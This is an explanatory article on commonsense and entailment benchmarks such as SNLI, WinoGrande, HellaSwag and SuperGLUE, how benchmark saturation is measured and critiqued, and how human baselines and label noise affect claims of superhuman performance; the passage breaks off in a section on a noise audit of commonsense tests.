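# Saturated Language-Understanding Benchmarks and Testing Before High-Stakes Use

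## What do commonsense and entailment benchmarks test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. From about 2015, researchers mainly used commonsense and entailment benchmarks to measure how well these models handled English. Commonsense benchmarks test everyday knowledge, such as that a trash bag makes a better pillow than a tin can. Entailment benchmarks test whether a model can judge if one text makes another likely to be true.

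In late 2026 the best models score near or above the human level on most of these tests, and their developers omit many of the older ones from their reports. People also ask these models medical, legal and financial questions, where a wrong answer can do real harm. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared the published results of four top-ranked models in August 2026. None of the four had a published score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, or on three once-standard tests of mathematics and coding. They add that a developer may drop a test because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove that the test has become too easy.

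### Entailment: SNLI and MultiNLI

One text entails another when a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. This is looser than entailment in logic, where the second text must follow with certainty. Researchers also call the task of judging entailment natural language inference, and they call the first text the premise and the second the hypothesis.

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," because the same dogs cannot run and sit at once. The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise does not establish either. Entailment also has a direction, since "There are animals outdoors" does not entail that two dogs are running.

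The example comes from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to some 2,500 online workers. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) describes the resulting corpus, SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each worker saw only the caption of a photograph and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. The photograph still mattered because it fixed what the sentences were about. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences concern the same sinking. Almost no pair of ordinary sentences would count as a contradiction without the assumption that they describe the same event. But Bowman and colleagues point out that if this assumption applied to every pair, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict one about eating a sandwich.

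SNLI's premises are image captions, which describe visible scenes, so it has little about time, belief or obligation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so a model gets one score on those five ("matched") and another on the other five ("mismatched").

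SNLI and MultiNLI each have three possible answers in nearly equal numbers, so random guessing gets about a third right. Always choosing the most common answer scores 34.3% on SNLI, and 36.5% and 35.6% on the two halves of MultiNLI.

### Commonsense: four multiple-choice tests

In 2011 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of commonsense as an alternative to the Turing test. Its items, called Winograd schemas, ask what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" means the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Nothing else in the sentence changes, so the solver has to know something about objects and containers. Experts wrote 273 such items, and by 2019 models scored around 90% on some versions of the test.

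**WinoGrande** is a larger successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences, each pair prompted by a word from a random WikiHow article. A blank replaces the pronoun, and the model fills it with one of two names or objects, so random guessing scores 50%. Of 77,000 questions, 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. A program then removed items that a model could answer from statistical patterns. This often removed one sentence of a pair and left the other, which lost the one-word flip that was the point of the original design. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate that about a third of the questions have no partner. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half, and says that many of the remaining sentences are not Winograd schemas.

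**HellaSwag** gives a model the start of a scene and four endings, and the model picks what happens next. Guessing earns 25%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) took 25,000 scenes from video captions and 45,000 from WikiHow. The right ending is the one in the source. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the builders kept those that another model had trouble telling from the real one. *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces an item that starts with a man being pulled along on a water ski. The right ending is that he "struggles a little bit as he talks about it", and one wrong ending has him sitting in a boat with three other people. The right ending is slightly odd, but it counts as right because it is what the caption went on to describe.

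**Social IQA** covers people's motives and reactions. Each question has three options, so the chance score is 33.3%. In one example, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the options for what Alex will want to do next are to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, had workers turn a database of 24,000 short everyday events into 37,588 questions. Some wrong options are right answers to a different question about the same scene, such as what Alex did before the spill, which keeps their style close to that of the correct option.

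**Physical IQA**, or PIQA, pairs a practical goal with two possible solutions, so random guessing would score about 50%. In one example, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the solutions are to blow into a tin can or a trash bag and then close it with a rubber band. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) sent workers to the do-it-yourself site instructables.com for ideas, because people without a prompt tend to think only of kitchen and garage tools. In roughly 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by one or two words.

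### The collections: GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE and SuperGLUE each combine several older tests into one score. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) has nine tasks, with texts from film reviews, news, Wikipedia, fiction and the question site Quora. Four of the tasks, including MultiNLI, are forms of entailment. In the others, the model judges, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. GLUE has no single chance score. Uninformed guessing scores zero on the grammar task's scale, while always giving the most common answer scores 65.1% on the task made from Winograd schemas. None of the models in the original paper scored higher than that on the Winograd task.

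*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) presents eight harder tasks, chosen partly from about 30 proposals by other researchers. Two of the tasks come from GLUE. In BoolQ, one of the new tasks, the model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a yes-or-no question that someone typed into Google. In COPA, also new, the model picks the cause or effect of a given sentence. For example, the cause of "My body cast a shadow over the grass" is "The sun was rising," not "The grass was cut." Always giving the most frequent answer scores an average of 47.1 across the eight tasks.

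SuperGLUE's organisers wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve. They excluded any that required specialist knowledge, such as understanding medical notes, so a SuperGLUE score was never evidence of how well a model reads a patient's file. Yet they called the benchmark a "general-purpose evaluation of language understanding", and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how that phrase helped turn these scores into a general marker of progress for the field.

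### How a model gets its score

Most of these tests use accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, which is only meaningful when compared with the score expected from guessing. An accuracy of 75% is halfway from chance to a perfect score on Physical IQA, where guessing gets 50%, but two thirds of the way on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%. When one answer is much more common than the others, researchers often add the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

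GLUE and SuperGLUE average over tasks. With T tasks and a score s for each, the overall score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

Every task has the same weight in the overall score, whatever its size. In GLUE, the Winograd task has 146 test items and the Quora task has 391,000, but a nine-point gain on either one raises the overall score by one point.

Benchmark builders normally divide their items into three splits. A model learns from the training split, researchers pick settings on the development (or validation) split, and the test split gives the final score. SNLI has 550,152 pairs in its training split and 10,000 in each of the other two, and no caption appears in more than one split. SuperGLUE's organisers kept the test answers private and allowed each user two submissions a day and six a month, to stop people from tuning a model to the test. WinoGrande's test answers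 are also private, so many researchers report results on the 1,267 validation items instead, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes.

Around 2019 the usual method was fine-tuning. Researchers took a model that had already learned from general text, such as Google's BERT, and trained it further on the benchmark's own training split. Sap and colleagues describe the procedure for Social IQA. They joined the scene, the question and one answer option into a single text, and the model turned that text into a number. They did the same for the other two options and converted the three numbers, l₁ to l₃, into probabilities:

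$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{e^{l_1}+e^{l_2}+e^{l_3}}$$

Numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first option counts as the model's answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that the correct option gets a higher probability.

Today researchers mostly use prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. They put the item into the model's input, sometimes after a few solved examples ("few-shot"), and score the response in one of two ways. The first is to multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text in an ending, and count the most probable of the four endings as its answer. Longer endings tend to get lower probabilities, so many researchers correct for length. The second is to let the model write a reply and take the answer from it. This can fail for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops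 in LLMs?* (2026) leaves out its MMLU results because Google's Gemma models began their replies with prose and hit the length limit. A fine-tuned score from 2019 and a prompted score from 2026 on the same benchmark don't measure quite the same thing, because the older model was trained on thousands of items in the same format.

### When models passed the human scores

The six tests below came out in 2018 and 2019, and people initially scored well above models on all of them. The human figures come mostly from paid online workers. All figures are percentages or points out of 100.

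| Benchmark | Guessing or commonest answer | Best model in the original paper | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (2018) | differs by task | 70.0 | 87.1 (added in 2019) |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | 47.1 | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 25.0 | 47.3 | 95.6 |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 50.0 | 79.1 | 94.0 |
| Social IQA (2019) | 33.3 | 64.5 | 84.4 |
| Physical IQA (2019) | 50.0 | 77.1 | 94.9 |

GLUE was the first of these benchmarks on which models passed the human score. OpenAI's first GPT model averaged 72.8 and BERT 80.2, and by early July 2019, some fifteen months after GLUE appeared, the best system averaged 88.4 against the human 87.1. By Wang and colleagues' count, models led on only four of the nine tasks, and people still led by nearly eight points on one of the entailment tasks. GLUE's organisers also supplied a harder test of entailment, a set of hand-written pairs used for diagnosis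 and left out of the main score. Models reached 0.42 on it that same month, compared with 0.80 for people.

SuperGLUE was meant to give models some room to improve again, and its organisers expected the nearly 20-point gap between models and humans to be hard to close. Models had closed it by 2021, according to that year's overview *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*.

HellaSwag began with the widest gap between models and people of the six benchmarks, about 48 points. Researchers built it because BERT had come within two points of human accuracy on an earlier version, SWAG, months after its release. Models have been slower to match people on WinoGrande than on GLUE. UNICORN had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande by January 2022, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt, both below the human score of 94.0%.

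Frontier developers now commonly report results on graduate-level science questions, long software tasks and computer use instead, according to the survey by Agarwal and Jain. Of the tests in this section, only HellaSwag and BoolQ appear in the survey, in Indian-language versions reported for the Indian model Param2. The English originals are still used in research on small models, which have room to improve on them. For example, *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) uses HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ.

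These benchmarks are also used to check whether altering a model has damaged it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports such a check on Gemma models, using 500 items from each test with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Before the alteration, the largest version, with 31 billion parameters, scored 91.6% on WinoGrande and 89.8% on BoolQ but only 75.6% on HellaSwag, about 20 points below the human score. These results come from a mid-sized model in one particular set-up, so they don't show what the best systems can do. All three scores changed by less than a point after the alteration, but with so few items the check could have missed a real change of several points.

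## When is a benchmark saturated, and what makes it so?

A saturated benchmark no longer helps researchers choose between the best models, because those models all score near its ceiling and the remaining gaps are too small to trust. Researchers use different rules to decide when a benchmark is saturated, so the same benchmark can count as saturated under one rule but not another.

### Three rules for calling a benchmark saturated

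The simplest rule is that a benchmark is saturated once a model reaches the human score. By this rule, GLUE was saturated in 2019. But a benchmark can still separate models that score above people, for example when people score 87 and two models score 90 and 97. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, reject the rule for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no human score or only an inconsistent one.

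Another rule counts how many models score above a fixed mark. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, call a benchmark saturated when more than half of the models they tested score above 80%. They tested 41 freely downloadable models of up to 9 billion parameters on matching a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" to the right command from a list. On SNIPS, a test with only seven commands, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 20.8% on the study's overall average.

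The verdict on SNIPS is convincing, but an 80% mark can miss other saturated benchmarks. On MASSIVE, a test with 60 voice-assistant commands, none of the models passed 80%, so by this rule it is unsaturated. Yet when Ganesh and colleagues compared the five best models on it in all ten pairs, over 500 items, they found no statistically significant difference. The rule also depends on which models researchers include. If 23 weak models were added to the SNIPS comparison, the share of models scoring above 80% would fall to half, and SNIPS would no longer count as saturated even though the best models had not changed.

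Akhtar and colleagues look only at the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. They call it stagnated when those scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. They calculate it from the five best scores on a leaderboard, a public table of models' scores. They write these scores as fractions, where s₁ is the highest and s₅ is the fifth highest.

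The gap between these two scores has to be weighed against chance, because a different sample of items would have given slightly different scores. The usual measure of such variation is the standard error. For a model with accuracy s on n items it is √(s(1 − s)/n), so it shrinks as the test gets longer. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root, which they call the effective test size, so a test of 10,000 items counts as 100. The standard error of the gap is then

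$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}$$

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives R, and R gives the index S:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

S is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call S very low below 0.01, low below 0.3, moderate below 0.7, high below 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above.

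Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, and the first and fifth models score 0.96 and 0.94. The two products s(1 − s) are 0.0384 and 0.0564, which add up to 0.0948. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.031. R is then 0.02 divided by 0.031, or about 0.65, and S is about 0.66, which counts as moderate saturation, just short of high.

When all 10,000 items are counted, the standard error drops to about 0.0031, R rises to about 6.5, and S is practically zero. The top model made 400 mistakes and the fifth made 600, a difference that would be statistically significant on any ordinary test. Akhtar and colleagues also tried ignoring the test size, which gives an S above 0.99. The same two scores can therefore indicate very low, moderate or very high saturation, depending on how much weight the formula gives to the number of items.

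Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and very low saturation. But a larger test measures accuracy more precisely, so if saturation means that nobody can separate the best models, a low value for a large test may be correct. A better reason to discount n is that some errors don't shrink as items are added, such as those caused by leaderboards using different prompts and scoring rules. The square root is a compromise and doesn't estimate how large those errors are.

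The choice also matters for real benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues work through five: LiveBench (mixed tasks with regularly updated questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems), LiveCodeBench (programming), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The last two columns of the table show the same calculation with every item counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | R | S | R with full n | S with full n |
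|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues give the usual convention that a gap is statistically significant when R is above 1.96. With the square root, none of the five benchmarks exceeds that threshold, not even Humanity's Last Exam with its gap of 11.4 points. TruthfulQA's R of 0.78 means that its spread is smaller than one standard error, although Akhtar and colleagues write that the spread exceeds the uncertainty. With the full n, the top models remain indistinguishable on LiveBench and MATH-500 and differ clearly on the other three. The practical change is largest for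 LiveCodeBench, which has high saturation on the published index even though its 1,000 items are enough to tell the first model from the fifth.

Both calculations rank the five benchmarks in the same order, and the two orders also mostly agree across the 60 benchmarks in the full study. Akhtar and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions, where 1 would mean an identical order. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category when the researchers used the full n, compared with 23.3% when they ignored test size and 48.3% when they used the top three models instead of the top five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

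The formula also wrongly treats the models' scores as independent. All the models answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong, so the formula usually overstates the uncertainty about the gap between two models. Ganesh and colleagues avoided this problem on MASSIVE with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The test requires each model's answer to each item, which a table of overall scores doesn't provide.

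### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks mentioned in them. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. The final 60 include GLUE, SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Physical IQA and Social IQA.

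Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. The study's main result, that "nearly half" of the benchmarks reach 0.7, depends on using the square root of n. Using the full n lowers S for every benchmark whose top scores differ, so the count of 29 could not rise. In the table above, three benchmarks have high or very high saturation with the square root, and only LiveBench still does with the full n, barely.

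The leaderboards also raise doubts because many omit new models, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. Developers also stop reporting results on old tests such as MMLU, on which several frontier models have scored above 90, according to Agarwal and Jain. The top five on an old benchmark may therefore be last year's models, whose scores can't show whether the benchmark would distinguish between this year's models.

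### Age and test size

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) gives a rate of 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, with average S values of 0.51 and 0.60. This raw trend is not statistically significant. However, in a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of S.

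Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of a benchmark's age to exposure. Developers tune their models against the same fixed target for years, and test items or close variants can leak into training data. But a test from 2018 was also designed to challenge the models of 2018, so it may be saturated today because it is easy for current models. The study uses a single snapshot of each leaderboard, so it can't separate these explanations.

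One of the study's results fits poorly with the exposure explanation. If heavy use contributes to saturation, then among benchmarks of the same age, the popular ones should be more saturated. After adjusting for age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and the number of citations (a correlation of 0.22, p = 0.12), and almost none between saturation and the number of developer reports that used the benchmark (0.05, p = 0.73). They conclude that exposure builds up over time regardless of a benchmark's popularity. That is possible, but citations and developer reports are the study's most direct measures of how much attention a benchmark received.

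Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula for S includes test size. With top scores of 0.96 and 0.94, S would be about 0.96 for a test with 100 items and 0.66 for one with 10,000. Small tests can't resolve small differences between models, but that follows from the arithmetic of sampling, and the correlation between test size and S adds little evidence for it.

### Private tests, open-ended answers and expert authors

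Many benchmark builders keep their test answers private, as SuperGLUE's did. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar and Reuel state that private test sets have no protective effect.

The data are too thin to show whether keeping a benchmark private affects saturation. The conference version of the paper counts four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, while the copy on a co-author's website counts eight and 52. If two of four private benchmarks were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%. With four of eight, it would still run from about 16% to 84%. Private benchmarks could saturate much more slowly or much faster than public ones, and a sample this small would probably not show it. The benchmarks also weren't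 randomly assigned to be public or private. Builders may keep a test private because they expect developers to target it, which would hide any benefit of secrecy.

The study provides more evidence on answer formats. It compares 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, to 31 of similar age with open-ended answers. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between the two groups. This makes a very large advantage for open-ended answers unlikely, but with groups this small, the shares of saturated benchmarks would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to reach statistical significance.

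Benchmarks in several languages were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average compared with 49. The study's abstract also states that expert-made tests hold up better, but the body of the paper puts this more cautiously and notes that these groups differ in age too. Several expert-made tests, including BIG-Bench Hard, were still unsaturated after long use, but MATH-500, which the study also lists as expert-made, had an S of 0.92.

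### Saturation and stagnation

The five best models on LiveBench are about one point apart, but they score only around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as stagnation because better models could still pull ahead. They expect a stagnated benchmark to become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel give the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example.

S can't distinguish stagnation from saturation. That would require an independent estimate of the benchmark's ceiling, but Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far instead. This puts the best model at the ceiling by definition, so S only measures how close together the top five models' scores are. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks therefore include an unknown number that have merely stagnated.

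The true ceiling can also be well below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that on some tasks the input doesn't contain everything that determines the right answer, so no model can be fully reliable however large it is. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

$$\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the question, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the question removes. Four equally likely answers give 2 bits of uncertainty. If the question rules out two of them and leaves the other two equally likely, it removes 1 bit, and the ceiling is 0.5. More context can raise the ceiling if the missing information exists, as when a further medical test would settle a diagnosis, but not if the right answer is a matter of taste.

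Majumdar then applied the saturation index to benchmarks for different kinds of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, whose answers can be checked exactly, all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, and most had top scores well below the maximum. Two question-answering tests with ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, also had top scores well below the maximum. Low ceilings on the ambiguous tasks would explain these plateaus, but so would stagnation.

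Looking at the errors can help decide between the two. On MASSIVE, Ganesh and colleagues found that the most common mistake for 21 of the 41 models was to label a request to play music as a question about music. The models came from different developers and differed widely in size, so a flaw in any one model can't explain the pattern. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the two labels overlap. If they do, part of the gap between the top scores and 100% comes from the answer key, and better models won't close it. If the best models are instead missing clear questions that have correct answer keys, those models still have room to improve.

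### When saturation is good news

A spelling test that every model passes is useless for ranking models, but it may be good evidence that they can spell. Akhtar and colleagues argue more generally that if a test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, saturation near its ceiling can mean that models have mastered the task. Models can also reach the ceiling by learning a shortcut in the items. A hospital or court that only needs to know whether a model is good enough may not care which one is slightly better. It does need to know the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability it is said to measure, and S does not provide that information.

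Schmon adds in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same benchmark can be valid for one model and not for another, because what a score shows depends partly on what the developers optimised the model for. For example, a fine-tuned model's high score is weaker evidence of a general ability than the same score from a model that had never seen the format. Schmon therefore treats saturation as a reason to check again whether the test measures what it should, while others treat it only as a reason to make harder tests.

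A harder test does not always separate models better. The hardest test Ganesh and colleagues used was Powerplay11, made from real requests to a fantasy cricket service, and the best model scored 53.7% on it. The models' scores were more spread out on two easier tests, from a health-supplement shop and a mattress shop.

### Refreshing and retiring tests

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark builders to publish the uncertainty of scores and the gaps between top models, along with the best result. They also recommend larger tests and separate scores for sub-skills, since two models with the same average can fail on different kinds of items. They say builders should state in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark, for instance once its saturation index stays high. Akhtar and Reuel see a particular risk in regulations that list fixed benchmarks, because officials often can't update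 the lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

Another recommendation is to keep adding new items, as Dynabench does by having people write questions that current models get wrong. New items limit the damage from leaks, but they don't guarantee that a test will tell the best models apart. For example, LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, but it has the highest S of the five benchmarks in the table.

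The advice on retirement needs a safeguard because of the square root in the index. Retiring every benchmark with an S above 0.7 would eliminate LiveCodeBench, which can still separate its first and fifth models when all its items are counted. Comparing the top models item by item before retiring a test would catch such cases. A retired test can also still have a minor use. Ganesh and colleagues advise researchers to give SNIPS less weight when comparing new models but keep it for comparisons with older results.

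## Does a near-human score mean near-human understanding?

A model that reaches the human score on a natural language understanding (NLU) benchmark has matched the score of a particular group of people on particular items under particular conditions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) traces how researchers obtained the human scores on SuperGLUE and on SQuAD, a reading test about Wikipedia passages. The methods differed so much that "human performance" means something different on almost every test.

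### Where human scores come from

The first five tests in the table belong to SuperGLUE. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and RTE tests entailment. In WiC, the solver decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. MultiRC and ReCoRD test reading comprehension. The last column shows the best model's lead over people in 2023, in points.

| Test | Who answered | Items they answered | Hourly pay | Scoring | Model's lead |
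|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 5 online workers per item | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | majority vote | 3.4 |
| RTE | 5 online workers per item | 500 of 3,000 | $17.00 | majority vote | 2.4 |
| WiC | 4 annotators | 300 of 1,400 | not given | average of individuals | −2.3 |
| MultiRC | 4 native speakers | all 166 | not given | majority vote | 7.8 |
| ReCoRD | 2,257 online workers | all 10,000 | $3.60 | not given | 4.7 |
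| SQuAD 1.1 | at least 3 online workers per question | all | $9.00 | one worker against the others | 8.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | about 5 online workers per question | all | $10.50 | majority vote | 4.1 |

On BoolQ, people scored 89.0 and the best model scored 92.4. But the people answered only 100 items, so the 95% confidence interval for their score is about 83 to 95. The model's score falls within that range, which means its lead could be due to chance in which items the people were given.

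The scoring method can matter even more. Suppose each person gets 85% of yes-or-no items right, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of five such people would be right about 97% of the time, so a model that scores 90% would do better than the typical person but worse than the vote. In practice, people tend to miss the same items, so voting helps them less than this, but the human scores for WiC and BoolQ still measure different things. The SQuAD 1.1 method is probably the harshest on people. It compared one worker's answer with the other workers' answers, so two people who marked slightly different stretches of text for the same answer could count as disagreeing.

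Tedeschi and colleagues also suspect that low pay lowered human scores. That is reasonable, but nobody tested it by paying different groups different rates for the same items, and the poorly paid ReCoRD workers scored 91.7, higher than the well-paid BoolQ workers. Haste may also have lowered scores, since the SQuAD 1.1 workers were advised to finish five questions in two minutes.

Some of the conditions favoured people. For BoolQ and five other SuperGLUE tasks, workers first practised on 30 items, and only those who scored at or above the median took the real test. The human score on these tasks therefore comes from the better half of the workers. However, 30 practice items is far fewer than the thousands that a fine-tuned model learned from.

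Tedeschi and colleagues point out that language researchers have no opponent like Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion whom IBM's Deep Blue had to play, and often settle for a vague estimate of what people can do. They conclude that in 2023 there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, and no proof of the opposite, because nobody had run a fair comparison. They ask benchmark builders to report who the annotators were, how they were trained and paid, and what each of them answered. Some of this has since entered reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires reports to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's.

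### How a faulty answer key limits scores

Label noise is variation or error in the human answers that a benchmark counts as correct. Tedeschi and colleagues found plenty of it in SuperGLUE. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The answer key lists yes, although the passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". In a MultiRC item about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. In another, about an art collector who died at 81, the key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" but rejects "81" and "80", so no consistent reader can get full marks.

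Tedeschi and colleagues hand-picked these examples from tasks with suspiciously low human scores. The examples show that errors exist but not how common they are, and the share of errors determines the highest score a good reader can reach.

If a 1,000-item test has 50 wrong answers in its key, a reader who answers every item correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 97% has matched the key on 970 items. At most 950 of those items can be correctly keyed, so the model must have given the key's wrong answer on at least 20. If it missed ten of the correctly keyed items, it must have matched 30 of the 50 errors.

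More generally, let e be the share of wrong answers in the key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and b the share of the errors that it matches. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect reader scores 95%, because it gets every correctly labeled item right and never matches a wrong label. A worse reader that gets 97% of the correctly labeled items right and matches 70% of the wrong labels would score 95.7%. A model can match wrong labels because it has learned the annotators' habits from the training split or has seen the test items. On a yes-or-no question, it can also match a wrong label by misreading the passage, since there is only one wrong answer. HellaSwag also has faulty items, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

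People disagree about many items that have no clear error. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants answered six WiC items. One was whether "line" has the same sense in "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" and "A dedicated line". The answer in the key is yes, but 14 of the 25 participants said no.

Disagreement of this kind can make a model look superhuman. Suppose readers split 60 to 40 on a tenth of the items, and the answer key follows the majority. A person who gets everything else right and gives an honest opinion on the split items would average 96%. A model that has learned to predict the majority answer would score 100% without reading any better than that person.

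One way to check whether a near-human score reflects understanding is to score models only on items that people agree about. Tedeschi and colleagues describe a 2019 study of GLUE in which Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman kept only the items on which all five annotators gave the same answer. People's lead over models grew by more than three points on average. Part of that growth was automatic, because dropping items that people disagree about raises people's scores. But on some tasks the models' own scores also fell. Clear items should be easier for a good reader, so those models had probably learned quirks of the data.

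### A noise audit of two commonsense tests

In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured how much people disagree on commonsense items. They borrowed their method from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Noise* (2021) is about judgements that should be identical but aren't, such as the sentences different judges give for the same crime.

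Some judges are harsher than others across the board, and the book's term for this is level noise. In a commonsense test, it means that some annotators accept more statements as true than others do. If three people accept 50%, 60% and 70% of the same statements, the level noise is the standard deviation of those shares, about 0.08. Pattern noise arises when people differ on particular cases. Two annotators can each accept 60% of the statements and still disagree about which ones. To measure it, Kejriwal and colleagues took the standard deviation of the labels for each statement, which is zero when everyone agrees, and then calculated how much that figure varied across statements:

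$$\text{level noise} = \text{SD}(\bar{a}_1, \dots, \bar{a}_n), \qquad \text{pattern noise} = \text{SD}(s_1, \dots, s_m)$$

Here ā is the share of statements that one of the n annotators accepts, and s is the standard deviation of the labels for one of the m statements. The second measure would be zero if every statement were equally controversial, an odd property that Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge.

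The audit had two settings. The laboratory setting used TG-CSR, a benchmark about four situations such as a camping trip and a dental cleaning. Six annotators from the two research organisations labelled every item, and the most common label became the answer key (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023, *TG-CSR*). For each item, they rated an answer from 1 to 4 in one format and marked a sentence such as "It takes 1 h to set up a small tent" as true or false in the other. The second setting used ComVE, a test of whether sentences are plausible. For this test, 244 online workers labelled 2,000 sentences, with five labels for each sentence.

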